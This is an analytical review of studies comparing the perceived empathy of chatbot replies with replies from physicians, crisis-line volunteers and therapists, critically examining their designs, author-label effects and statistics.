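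In the lupus study the result changed with the language and the raters. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT4's proficiency in addressing patients' questions on systemic lupus erythematosus*, compared GPT-4 with five rheumatologists on 55 questions in Chinese and 40 in English. A panel of rheumatologists and a group of patients with lupus scored the answers from 0 to 10. Howcroft and colleagues' table gives these leads for GPT-4 on empathy:

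| Language | Rated by rheumatologists | Rated by patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.48 (significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |
| English | 0.13 (not significant) | 1.32 (significant) |

Specialists noticed a difference in Chinese and patients noticed one in English. This pattern doesn't suggest that either group is simply more easily swayed by warm wording than the other. The English result for patients needs some caution, because Xu and colleagues summarise the patients' ratings across both languages as comparable for the two kinds of answer. The overall conclusion that GPT-4 "outperformed" the rheumatologists is based on the other rheumatologists' scores, which were 0.46 points higher for GPT-4.

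### The two dermatology studies

Two of the comparisons favored dermatologists over chatbots, but they are less alike than their shared specialty suggests. *Comparing the quality of ChatGPT- and physician-generated responses to patients' dermatology questions* (Reynolds, Nadelman and colleagues, 2024) used questions that patients had sent through a clinic's message system and compared their own dermatologists' replies with GPT-3.5's. Physician raters found the dermatologists' replies significantly more empathetic. Lay raters also favored the dermatologists, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.09).

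These dermatologists could look up the patient's record and earlier messages, which most of the humans in the fifteen studies could not. A reply that mentions last month's treatment may well seem more caring than a generic one. However, the internal medicine study in the table also used clinicians' replies to their own patients, and GPT-4's replies were still rated more empathetic. The older model can't be the whole explanation either, since GPT-3.5 was rated much more empathetic than the humans on Reddit.

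Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI in health*, tested Med-PaLM 2, a Google model built for medical questions. It was a "Wizard-of-Oz" study, meaning that people did part of the system's work behind the scenes. One person described patients' photographs to the model in words, and an expert could block unsafe replies. Coders counted empathetic statements in the conversations. Dermatologists made more of them in total than the model, but the model made more of the compassionate kind. Howcroft and colleagues say that the dermatologists outperformed the model in "perceived empathy", although nobody rated how empathetic the conversations seemed.

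Li and colleagues pointed out that they had not told the model to use empathetic language. That can't explain why it lost, because researchers in the other studies generally didn't either. There is also little reason to think that skin complaints are unusually hard for chatbots. Jacobs, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models versus healthcare professionals in providing medical information*, doubt this too, and cite a study in which chatbots did better than humans on some dermatology questions.

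### The cancer study left out of the average

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. Howcroft and colleagues left the study out because putting it in both of their model groups would have counted those questions twice. They handled a similar problem elsewhere by keeping only the GPT-4 results.

The meta-analysis also contradicts itself about which chatbot was rated most empathetic. Its table puts Claude first, but its text describes GPT-4 as "scoring highest". The table is right, since Claude had the highest average in the original paper. Chen and colleagues' confidence intervals imply SMDs of roughly 1.2 for GPT-3.5, 1.3 for GPT-4 and 1.7 for Claude, all above the pooled 0.87. Leaving the study out therefore made the chatbots' average lead slightly smaller, if it changed it at all.

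Other studies confirm that the choice of chatbot matters. He et al. (2024), who collected the autism questions, also tested ERNIE Bot, a Chinese model. It scored slightly but not significantly below the physicians, while GPT-4 scored well above them. The pooled average covers only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and may not apply to the specialised chatbots that health services use.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

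Howcroft and colleagues rated nine of the fifteen studies at moderate risk of bias and six at serious risk, using ROBINS-I, a standard tool for judging non-randomised studies. Seven studies used questions that the researchers had selected, which may have favoured one side. Four relied on Reddit, where people often post because they can't get timely care elsewhere. In two, a human supervised the chatbot, so the scores didn't reflect the chatbot's work alone. Many papers did not report the averages and standard deviations needed to calculate an SMD, so Howcroft and colleagues had to approximate them.

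Fourteen of the fifteen studies used unvalidated measures of empathy, a problem that pooling can't fix. If raters tend to give replies higher empathy scores because they are longer or more polite, most of the studies share that error, and it remains in the average.

The forum questions and the doctors' answers might also have been in a model's training data. Howcroft and colleagues think any effect was probably small, and note that it could have lowered the chatbot's empathy ratings, since copying the doctors would have meant copying their less empathetic replies.

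Some raters were patients, including all 1,133 in the multiple sclerosis study, but every rater judged answers to other people's questions, so none of the fifteen studies found that patients rated ChatGPT as more empathetic than their own doctors. Howcroft and colleagues claim more than the ratings support when they write that text-based chatbots are "unlikely to cause harm through deficits in empathy". No study in the review followed a patient who had received a chatbot's reply to see whether its tone did harm.

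### Later reviews and newer models

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter et al., 2026) includes ten studies from a search up to the end of March 2025. In five of six direct comparisons with physicians, raters judged the AI's replies significantly more empathetic. The pooled standardized mean difference from four studies was 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60).

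This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because six of the ten studies, and three of the four pooled ones, are also in Howcroft and colleagues' review. The effects for those three also differ between the two reviews. Howcroft and colleagues put them at 1.44, 0.80 and 0.15, and the fourth study found practically no difference, so the average of the four is about 0.6. Richter and colleagues, who mention having to fill in missing variances, must have calculated some of the effects differently. For the multiple sclerosis study, at least, the published scores clearly support 0.15, so the 1.02 is probably too high.

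The fourth study, Yan and colleagues (2025), is the one that did not favour the AI. It compared ChatGPT with gastroenterologists on questions about inflammatory bowel disease and found average empathy scores of 3.98 and 3.95. In a subset of longer exchanges, where patient and physician had gone back and forth, raters found ChatGPT less empathetic than the physicians. Richter and colleagues report this, but still conclude that AI was at worst equivalent to humans. Neither dermatology study is among their ten.

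Jacobs and colleagues searched up to June 2025 and included twenty studies, mostly about accuracy. Professionals scored higher on empathy in some studies and ChatGPT did in others, and scores differed between English and Italian.

Few published comparisons seem to test the empathy of models from 2025 or 2026 against that of health professionals. Howcroft and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet evaluated GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 in this way, and Richter and colleagues list no model newer than GPT-4. Even recent papers can test older models. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (Muthukumar, December 2025) uses chatbot replies from January 2024, and its version of ChatGPT was GPT-3.5. It reports average compassion ratings of 4.1 out of 5 for both ChatGPT and Claude and 2.6 for health professionals.

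The study's design also favoured the chatbots. Muthukumar wrote nine imaginary scenarios, some of them about customer service or education, and recruited British health professionals online to answer them for modest pay. The professionals spent 8 to 15 minutes on the whole form, or less than two minutes per scenario. Thirty people then rated the replies, and longer ones typically scored higher.

*Exploring the Balance Between Artificial Intelligence and Human Expertise* used a newer system, the October 2025 version of ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-5 and a senior plastic surgeon answered questions about breast reconstruction, and a second surgeon graded the answers without knowing their source. ChatGPT-5 averaged 3.1 out of 4 over 40 questions. The grades covered accuracy, completeness, safety, nuance and agreement with guidelines, but not empathy.

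## Chatbots compared with crisis-line volunteers and therapists

The doctors in the health-care comparisons were mostly answering medical questions, and any kindness was extra. For crisis-line volunteers and therapists, responding to people's feelings is a large part of the work. Two studies published in early 2025 compared GPT-4 with people in these roles, and readers again rated the chatbot's replies higher.

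### Four experiments with the same ten stories

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants recruited online in Canada and the United States. The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts, five of happy experiences and five of painful ones. For each account, participants read one human reply and one GPT-4 reply, rated both for compassion and chose the one that better addressed the experience. The last experiment used only six of the accounts.

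The chatbot was a January 2024 version of GPT-4. The researchers gave it one vignette at a time and asked for an appropriate empathetic response. They collected five replies to each vignette and used them all. In most of the health-care studies, by contrast, nobody told the chatbot to be empathetic.

Lay people wrote the human replies in the first two experiments. Ten people answered every vignette, with instructions to be compassionate, and seven graduate students and research assistants ranked the replies. The researchers kept the five writers whose replies most often ranked highest. In the last two experiments, the human replies came from five volunteers at the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto, which runs telephone helplines and trains its volunteers extensively. Ovsyannikova and colleagues call these volunteers expert empathizers.

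The compassion score is the average of three items, each rated from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Participants judged how well a reply reflected the emotional state in the vignette, how compassionate it was, and how impersonal it was, with the last item reverse-scored. Most health-care studies use only one item, but all three items here are about the wording of a single message.

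| Experiment | Human authors | Raters | AI average | Human average | AI's lead, blind | AI's lead, authors disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected lay writers | 54 | 4.08 | 3.50 | 0.58 | – |
| 2 | Selected lay writers | 197 | 4.06 | 3.60 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 3 | Crisis-line volunteers | 247 | 4.08 | 3.47 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 4 | Crisis-line volunteers | 58 | 3.91 | 3.41 | – | 0.50 |

In the third experiment, the researchers told 121 raters which reply in each pair came from the AI, and the other 126 were blind to the source. The averages of 4.08 and 3.47 pool the two groups. Blind raters rated the AI 0.83 points higher than the volunteers, and informed raters rated it 0.38 points higher. Both leads were statistically significant, and so was the difference between them. Blind raters chose the AI's reply in 74% of pairs, and informed raters chose it in 62%. The AI's lead was also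 larger for painful experiences (0.71) than for happy ones (0.51).

These tests account for chance variation in the choice of raters but not in the choice of writers, and five volunteers from one organisation can't represent crisis workers in general. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also had the raters fill in an empathy questionnaire, Davis's Interpersonal Reactivity Index, and found no credible evidence that their scores affected how they rated either kind of reply.

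### What disclosure took away

Telling raters who the authors were removed somewhat more than half of the AI's lead in both experiments that tested it:

(0.65 − 0.27) ÷ 0.65 = 58% against the lay writers

(0.83 − 0.38) ÷ 0.83 = 54% against the volunteers

The researchers compared people who saw two true labels with people who saw none. They never put a false author on a reply, so the result isn't quite the label effect. The AI's lead could have shrunk because informed raters scored the AI lower, scored the humans higher, or both.

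The remaining difference still favoured the AI. The University of Toronto's article about the study, *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*, is misleading on this point. It says that participants' preference "shifted" when they learned that a reply came from AI, which sounds as if they came to prefer the human replies. They didn't, and in the fourth experiment, where every reply was correctly labelled, the AI led by 0.50 points. The article also calls the volunteers professionals.

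Ovsyannikova and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall. People may be biased against anything a machine wrote, or they may reasonably doubt that a system without feelings can care. The ratings can't separate these explanations, because either would lead people to give a lower mark.

### Understanding, validation and caring

The fourth experiment was meant to find out why raters saw more compassion in the AI's replies. Besides rating each reply's compassion, the 58 participants answered nine questions about how responsive it was, three for each of three qualities.

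| Quality | What the questions covered | AI | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Paraphrasing the experience, asking more about it, expressing understanding | 3.23 | 2.99 |
| Validation | Agreeing with the person, validating their feelings, exclamations and judgments | 3.54 | 3.24 |
| Caring | Expressing empathy, offering support, concern or comfort | 3.24 | 2.69 |

The AI scored higher on all three qualities, leading by 0.55 points in caring, 0.30 in validation and 0.24 in understanding. The paper lists the AI's overall responsiveness score as 3.24, but its scores for the three qualities average 3.34, so its overall lead was probably 0.36 points, not the 0.27 implied by the printed figures.

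The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which splits the AI's half-point lead in compassion into a part that goes along with the higher responsiveness scores and a part that remains when responsiveness is held constant. The confidence interval for the first part runs from 0.18 to 0.39 points, or about a third to nearly four fifths of the lead. The second part was also significant, so the three qualities account for only some of the gap. The rest could come from anything the nine questions leave out, such as fluency or length.

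Even so, the analysis doesn't show that responsiveness caused the higher compassion scores. The same people rated the same replies on both measures, and the questions overlap, since "expressing empathy" counts towards caring. Anyone who found a reply compassionate would probably have called it caring too.

### Does crisis-line training show in one reply?

In a supplementary analysis, Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared the volunteers' replies with those of the selected lay writers. Raters found the volunteers no more compassionate and preferred neither group. If compassion ratings don't distinguish trained helpers from untrained ones, the chatbot's lead over the trained helpers is less meaningful than it seems.

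Selection may be part of the explanation. The researchers chose the five most compassionate of ten lay writers but included all five volunteers. Any benefit from the volunteers' training would have shown only if it was larger than the lay writers' advantage from selection.

Ovsyannikova and colleagues instead cite the strains of the work, such as time pressure, severe cases and compassion fatigue. These may well wear down a volunteer on a night shift, but in this study no caller was waiting and the people in the vignettes were invented.

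The training also might not show in a single written reply. These volunteers normally work by telephone, where they can hear a caller's voice, ask a question, wait, and adjust to the answer. With a written vignette, they had to respond at once, without first asking what was wrong.

Alternatively, the training may affect the replies in ways the three items don't measure. A good question or a check on someone's safety may matter a great deal to a caller without making a message sound more compassionate.

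The AI led the lay writers by 0.67 points on vignettes about painful experiences and by 0.24 on happy ones. It led the volunteers by 0.71 and 0.51. So the volunteers did about as well as the lay writers on the painful vignettes and worse on the happy ones, which crisis-line work does little to prepare people for. The comparison is rough because different raters judged the two groups, but the volunteers' training gave them no visible advantage even on the painful vignettes, where it should help most.

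In *Therapists React to Study* (Tobin, 2025), therapists who commented on the experiments made a similar objection. Carrie Torn, a clinical social worker, said that the raters had judged compassion in written language, "not relational presence". Alex Penrod, a counsellor, said that people express much of their empathy through faces and gestures, and may never have learned to express it as precisely in text. His point applies better to a therapist's office than to a helpline, where callers hear a voice but can't see a face.

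### ChatGPT and thirteen therapists

Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, gave the humans a better chance. ELIZA was a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. They recruited thirteen experts with at least five years' experience, mostly clinical psychologists. Nine had a background in couple therapy. The researchers told all thirteen that their replies would compete with ChatGPT's. Each expert had a month to answer nine of eighteen vignettes about couples, and colleagues who had not worked on a vignette voted for the best reply to it.

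ChatGPT 4.0 had a similar advantage, because the research team picked the best of several replies. The team also gave it a long prompt that defined the qualities to aim for, including therapeutic alliance, empathy and cultural competence. The therapists knew the comparison would cover these qualities, but the result still applies to a carefully instructed chatbot, not to the replies a person would get by typing in a problem.

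In March 2024, 830 Americans read the vignettes, each with either the therapist's reply or ChatGPT's, chosen at random. About 18% had been in couple therapy. They rated each reply from 1 to 7 on five statements: that it understood the speaker, was caring and understanding, was right for a therapy setting, was relevant to different backgrounds and cultures, and was something a good therapist would say. Only the second statement is plainly about empathy. The five ratings add up to a total between 5 and 35.

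Readers then guessed whether a therapist or ChatGPT had written each reply. They recognised therapists' replies 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2% of the time. This means they attributed 56.1% of therapists' replies and 48.8% of ChatGPT's to a therapist, a gap of about seven points, so they could barely tell the two apart, as Hatch and colleagues conclude. Hatch and colleagues also emphasise the small difference between the two recognition rates, but that difference doesn't measure whether readers could tell who wrote the replies. It would have been zero if readers had been right 90% of the time about both.

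Recognition rates varied widely between vignettes. For one, 78% of readers recognised the therapist's reply, and for another only 33% did. For ChatGPT's replies, the highest rate was 75%.

### Ratings and guesses

ChatGPT's replies averaged 27.72 and the therapists' 26.12. The gap of 1.6 points comes to about a third of a point on each seven-point item. Readers' guesses went with much larger differences:

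| Reader's guess | Therapist's reply | ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A therapist wrote it | 28.80 | 29.97 |
| ChatGPT wrote it | 22.74 | 25.50 |

ChatGPT's replies scored higher than therapists' replies whether readers believed a therapist or ChatGPT had written them. But replies scored 4.5 to 6 points higher when readers believed a therapist had written them. Hatch and colleagues call this an attribution bias and suggest that it may reflect "technophobia".

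Readers rated each reply before guessing who wrote it, so it is doubtful that believing a chatbot wrote a reply lowered its rating. A low opinion of the reply may instead have led them to think a chatbot wrote it. One of the five rating statements was that a good therapist would say such a thing, so anyone who disagreed had already partly judged whether a therapist wrote it. The researchers also added this analysis only after noticing the pattern. Showing how author labels affect ratings requires an experiment that assigns the labels.

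The table also gives reason to doubt the paper's effect size. Hatch and colleagues report ChatGPT's lead as a Cohen's *d* of 1.63, which would be very large. A gap of 1.6 points would produce that *d* only if the standard deviation were about one point. But the split between the two guesses alone implies a standard deviation of about 2.6, before counting any other disagreement between readers. Measured against the spread of individual ratings, *d* can be at most about 0.6, a medium difference. The reported *d* is so close to the gap in raw points that it may be that gap, reported by mistake.

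### Longer replies with more nouns

ChatGPT's replies were 1.9 times as long as the therapists'. Even after the researchers adjusted for length, ChatGPT's replies had about 31% more nouns and about 40% more adjectives. Hatch and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have put the couples' problems in context better, and that readers may have rated its replies higher for this reason. Nobody tested this explanation, and a reply can contain many adjectives without addressing the couple's situation.

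They also had a language model classify the 36 replies, and it classified ChatGPT's as more empathic (*d* = 0.75). After adjustment for length and parts of speech, the difference fell to 0.25, with an interval from −0.73 to 1.18, which is compatible with no difference or a large one in either direction. They adjusted only the model's classifications, not the readers' ratings, so it is unknown how far ChatGPT would have led in those ratings at equal length.

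This evidence doesn't support the news coverage very well. No couple in the study received support from AI or a therapist, yet Greenfield (2025), in *In a showdown of psychotherapists vs. ChatGPT, the latter wins*, wrote that the study suggests couples in distress could find as much support from AI as from a therapist. The researchers encouraged this reading by writing that the answer to whether AI could be a therapist "may be yes".

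### What therapists look for

Hatch and colleagues, whose team included clinicians, expected objections that a single reply to a vignette may not represent real therapy, that their measure was brief, and that other therapists might have written better replies. *Correction* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) later disclosed that the lead author earns money from seeing therapy clients, an interest unlikely to favour the chatbot.

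The most detailed criticism of chatbots' replies to such scripts comes from *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 17 licensed therapists answered two scripted conversations, message by message. In one, a person's family objected to a relationship. In the other, a person with depression and social anxiety became suicidal. The researchers gave chatbots the same messages and counted what the therapists and chatbots did in their replies.

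| Average per participant or chatbot | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 393 | 1,415 |
| Requests to say more | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Affirmation | 0.8 | 2.3 |

The therapists then read conversations with ChatGPT and two companion chatbots, Pi and Replika. They praised the validation and expressed empathy, but objected that the chatbots gave quick, generic advice and asked few questions. One pointed out that nobody knew whether the couple had been together for a week or three years. In the suicidal scenario, the therapists would have asked about intent, plans and means, and become much more directive.

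The therapists knew they were reading chatbot replies, which may have made them harsher. The counts don't depend on the therapists' opinions, though, and they show that therapists responded in a noticeably different way. This makes it more plausible that a compassion score misses part of what professionals do. Reassurance sounds kind to any reader, but a request to say more helps only when the person answers, which nobody does in a one-reply study. Scholich and colleagues had no untrained writers for comparison, so the therapists' habit of asking may not come from training.

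Therapists don't usually write to their clients, but those who provide internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy draft written responses as a regular part of treatment (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*). Comparing a chatbot with these therapists would be fairer than comparing it with volunteers used to the telephone.

A whole session gives professionals more to judge than a single reply. In *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?*, Erdem, Kafescioğlu and Başer (2026) used a much newer system, a version of ChatGPT 5.4 with detailed instructions for relationship therapy. A 24-year-old student exchanged written messages with it for an hour about a real problem she had with her partner. Twelve experienced supervisors of couple and family therapists then assessed the transcript without being told that the therapist was an AI, and only one recognized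 that it was.

The twelve supervisors rated the chatbot's validation of the client at 5.0 out of 7 and its systemic therapy skills at 3.9 on a scale from 0 to 6. Ten of them took it for a therapist with no more than 500 hours of client contact. All twelve criticised its pacing. Their complaints were that it interpreted too much, moved on too soon and left the client little room to explore, and one supervisor noticed that it used more words than the client did. The supervisors read only one transcript and had no human therapist's session to compare it with, so they might have found similar faults in a person. The client rated the session 5 out of 5, and her suggestion for improvement was longer answers.

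## The 2023 answers rated again under true and false author labels

Ruben and colleagues showed lay readers some of the replies from the 2023 Reddit comparison, with a label saying who had written each one. The labels were true for some readers and false for others. Neither the crisis-line experiments nor the couples study had done this. Varying the text and the label separately lets researchers measure the label's effect directly.

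The researchers picked 65 of the 195 exchanges at random. They left out replies that asked the person for more information, because these imply that the conversation went on. The 65 closely resembled the full set in length and in the clinicians' original ratings. GPT-3.5 had written the chatbot replies in December 2022, three years before the study came out.

The analysis covers 1,454 US residents with an average age of 42. Each read one question and one reply, labelled as a physician's or a chatbot's, and gave five ratings from 1 to 5. The empathy item was worded as in 2023.

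### The label and the text

| Actual author | Labelled "physician" | Labelled "chatbot" | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 | 0.35 |
| Physicians | 2.58 | 2.33 | 0.25 |
| ChatGPT's lead under the same label | 1.07 | 0.97 | |

Readers rated the same words an average of 0.30 points lower for empathy when they believed a chatbot had written them. Replacing a physician's text with ChatGPT's under the same label changed the rating by about 1.0 point. The published test statistics imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.13 to 0.47 for the label effect and 0.8 to 1.2 for the text effect. The label effect was slightly larger for ChatGPT's replies than for the physicians', but the difference was not statistically significant.

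When both replies were labeled truthfully, readers still rated ChatGPT's 0.72 points higher than the physicians' (3.30 against 2.58). ChatGPT's replies scored highest when readers thought a physician had written them. Ruben and colleagues nevertheless call it an ethical imperative to tell patients when a chatbot has helped write a reply.

When its authorship was disclosed, the AI lost 0.30 points in this study, similar to the 0.38 and 0.45 it lost in the crisis-line experiments. Its lead fell by less than a third here, from about 1.0 to 0.72, compared with more than half in those experiments. The percentage is smaller here mainly because the Reddit physicians' terse answers gave ChatGPT a bigger lead to begin with. The comparison is rough because Ruben and colleagues had no unlabelled group and their participants never saw two replies side by side.

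Ruben and colleagues describe both effects as large. They report a partial eta squared (the share of variation an effect accounts for once the other effects are set aside) of 0.60 for the text and 0.17 for the label, where 0.14 counts as large. But the degrees of freedom (1 and 59) show that they analysed average ratings per question, not individual people's ratings. Averaging removes much of the disagreement between people, so the same difference accounts for a larger share of the remaining variation. The label changed ratings by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, which is a modest effect.

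### Missing raters and two averages that don't fit

The researchers recruited 2,484 people and excluded 1,030 of them, or 41%. To stay in the analysis, a participant had to pass an attention check, summarise the patient's question accurately and correctly report who had supposedly written the reply. The groups that remained were very unequal:

| | Labelled "physician" | Labelled "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
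| ChatGPT's text | 475 people | 246 people |
| Physicians' text | 503 people | 230 people |

The article doesn't give the number of people excluded from each group. If the researchers assigned people to the four groups in equal numbers, they excluded about 62% of those told that the author was a chatbot and about 21% of those told that it was a physician. One plausible reason for the difference is that the instructions described a forum called AskDocs, so anyone who skimmed past the label would probably have assumed that a doctor was answering.

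Random assignment keeps groups comparable only if people don't drop out for reasons connected with the label. Someone who was told "chatbot", read a warm reply and decided that a person must have written it would have failed the check. Excluding such people would lower the average under the chatbot label and exaggerate the label effect. Excluding inattentive readers also exaggerates it, because a label can't influence someone who hasn't noticed it. The estimate of the text effect is less vulnerable to this problem, because similar numbers of readers remained for the two kinds of text under each label.

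Participants in other experiments have also misremembered the author labels. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), participants rated relationship advice by people and by GPT-4, and 288 of 931 could not correctly recall what they had been told about the author. However, the group told "AI" ended up the largest, so people don't always find a chatbot label harder to remember.

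For their main replication of the 2023 result, Ruben and colleagues report average empathy ratings of 3.25 for ChatGPT's replies and 2.60 for the physicians'. There is a problem here too, because these can't be averages over both labels. An average over both labels has to lie between the averages for each label, but 3.25 is lower than both of the averages for ChatGPT's replies (3.65 and 3.30), and 2.60 is higher than both of those for the physicians' (2.58 and 2.33).

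The article doesn't explain this, but the two figures are close to the averages under true labels, 3.30 and 2.58. The replication test has 63 degrees of freedom, so it covered 64 questions, while the analysis of all four groups seems to have covered 60. The chatbot-label groups averaged fewer than four readers per question, so a few questions probably had no readers left in one of those groups and were dropped from the larger analysis. Four extra questions could easily account for differences of 0.05 and 0.02 points.

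If this reconstruction is right, the replication compared ratings by readers who knew who had written each reply, while the clinicians in 2023 did not know. The gap of 0.65 points would then be a second estimate of ChatGPT's lead under true labels, not a test of the blind result. The effect size, Cohen's *d* of 0.56, isn't directly comparable with the SMDs of other studies because it is the gap divided by the spread of the question-by-question differences. Dividing by the spread of the ratings themselves gives about 0.8.

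### What the replies contained

Ruben and colleagues also tried to find out which features of the replies readers were responding to. Eleven undergraduate research assistants scored the replies on 13 features, from "not present" to "very present", with five or six assistants scoring each reply. The assistants didn't know who had written the replies, and nobody had mentioned chatbots during their training.

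| Feature (scored 1 to 3) | ChatGPT | Physicians | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems hurried or rushed | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
| Personalised, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encourages follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Structured response | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Non-judgmental language | 2.15 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| Validation of feelings or concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
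| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 | −0.32 |

ChatGPT's replies also contained more praise for seeking help and more biomedical and emotional information. Both sets of replies used the same amount of medical jargon. The article claims at one point that the chatbot's replies scored higher on every feature except jargon and seeming rushed, but they were also less directive.

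The ratings differ most on how much effort the writer seems to have made. The difference in validation, the feature closest to the report's definition of expressed empathy, is only about half as large as the difference in active listening, measured by *d*. The physicians' replies were mostly far shorter than ChatGPT's, and a two-line answer can seem rushed even if it is kind. Ruben and colleagues don't report adjusting the scores for length.

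The article prints one pair of replies in full. A 28-year-old was "freaking out" about a possible narrowing of the aorta, the main artery from the heart, after reading that untreated people live to 35 on average. ChatGPT wrote that the anxiety was "understandable", repeated the symptoms, and recommended a cardiologist and perhaps a mental-health professional. It did not mention the figure of 35. The physician wrote about 300 words, including "YOU are not a statistic", and pointed out that the figure concerned people who never get treatment. Someone using a checklist of features would find a good deal of validation and structure in ChatGPT's reply. The physician's reply addresses what the person actually feared, which no item on the checklist quite covers. The article gives no separate ratings for this pair.

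The researchers grouped features that tended to occur together to see how they related to the empathy ratings. In ChatGPT's replies, four groups together explained 22% of the variation in ratings. Only two of them mattered, a "relationship-oriented" group, including validation, reassurance and active listening, and a "conscientious" group, made up of collaborative language and not seeming rushed. In the physicians' replies, three groups explained 62% of the variation. The relationship-oriented group mattered there too, as did a group that combined structure with encouragement to follow up.

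The difference is probably due in part to how much the physicians' replies varied in how rushed they seemed. ChatGPT's replies almost never seemed rushed, so this feature could hardly separate its better replies from its worse ones. Empathy ratings for ChatGPT's replies also varied less from question to question, so chance disagreement between readers made up a larger share of the variation. Neither percentage shows that adding a feature to a reply would raise its rating. The coders, like the raters, may have scored many features higher in replies they liked.

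### A template, with length held down

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on length in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. They asked three language models and people with a background in psychology to answer 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support, and had other people rate the replies.

| Author of reply | Average words | Average empathy |
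|---|---|---|
| People | 234 | 3.71 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 4.18 |
| Llama 3.1 | 147 | 4.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 166 | 4.20 |

All three models scored higher than the people, although two wrote much shorter replies and the third wrote replies of the same average length as the people's. Longer replies therefore can't explain the models' lead of nearly half a point. That lead is about half the text effect that Ruben and colleagues found, although the writers, questions and models all differed.

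Raters in the study marked which of ten "tactics" each phrase used, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing the person's situation or giving advice. The models paraphrased in 97% to 100% of their replies and validated feelings in 90% to 96%. They never shared a personal experience, which people did in 17% of replies, and seldom asked questions.

The tactics also follow a regular order. Most model replies begin by alternating paraphrase and validation, then move to advice, information and more paraphrase, sometimes with encouragement in between. This short pattern fits 88% to 92% of the models' replies and 61% of replies written by people. A longer version fits 83% to 90% of the models' replies and accounts for most of the text in them. It fits fewer replies from newer models, including GPT-4o (60% to 83%).

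Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that people like the models' replies because of this template. The counts alone can't establish that, since most of the human replies also fitted the short pattern but scored lower. The counts do suggest that different people would get much the same reply from a model, which a study like Ruben's could not detect because each participant read only one reply.

Emotional wording may also play a part. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, by Burns, Bice and colleagues, found that replies by ChatGPT and Gemini to patients' questions contained more emotions, and more varied ones, than physicians' replies. The chatbots' replies were also longer and harder to read.

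### Empathy or general approval

Besides empathy, Ruben and colleagues' participants rated the quality of the information, how much they trusted the reply, how good it was, and how much they would like a doctor to answer them that way. All five ratings changed in nearly the same way. The figures below are averages calculated from the four groups.

| Rating | Text effect (ChatGPT's lead) | Label effect ("physician" over "chatbot") |
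|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| How good the reply was | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Quality of information | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Trust | 0.82 | 0.36 |

Each participant very probably formed one overall opinion of the reply and used it to answer all five questions. If the empathy question measured something distinct, one might expect the chatbot label to affect it more than the others, because people who doubt that a machine can care should still be able to judge whether its information is good. The label did affect empathy ratings more than quality ratings, but it affected trust ratings slightly more than either.

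It is also possible that the five qualities do go together in a careful reply. Group averages can't separate these explanations, so a high empathy rating in this study is hard to distinguish from a favourable opinion of the reply.

Some studies use rating scales that confuse empathy with quality. In *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses* (Chen, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), people with cancer rated empathy from "very poor" to "very good", the labels the 2023 study used for quality of information.

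More specific questions can show differences that a general rating misses. Festor and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with four statements about each piece of relationship advice. GPT-4's advice scored higher than people's for overall satisfaction (4.02 against 3.58), for seeming to detect the other person's emotional state (4.08 against 3.56) and for seeming motivated to engage with them empathetically (4.23 against 3.92). People's advice scored slightly higher on whether the author seemed "to experience similar emotions or situations", but the difference was not significant.

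So readers who were pleased with a piece of advice did not automatically credit its author with every kind of empathy, even though Festor and colleagues had deliberately chosen advice that earlier readers thought sounded human. The other two empathy scores did follow overall satisfaction closely. The result of a single "empathy" item would therefore depend on which kind each reader had in mind.

### How well judges agree

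In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, differences between raters also accounted for more of the variation in scores (27% to 32%) than differences between texts did (19% to 22%). One person's rating therefore depends more on that person's rating habits than on the text.

Averaging helps. If the text accounts for a fifth of the variation in single ratings, the share it accounts for in the average of *n* different people's ratings is

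0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ *n*)

That is 50% for four raters and 79% for fifteen. If Ruben and colleagues' raters were similar, their scores for individual replies under the chatbot label are rather unreliable, because about four people read each reply. Their averages over about sixty questions are much more reliable, because chance errors largely cancel out.

Agreement among raters still doesn't show that they noticed the right things. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared how three communication experts, crowdworkers (lay people paid online for small tasks) and language models judged 200 text conversations in which one person offered another support. The judges answered 21 questions from four rating schemes.

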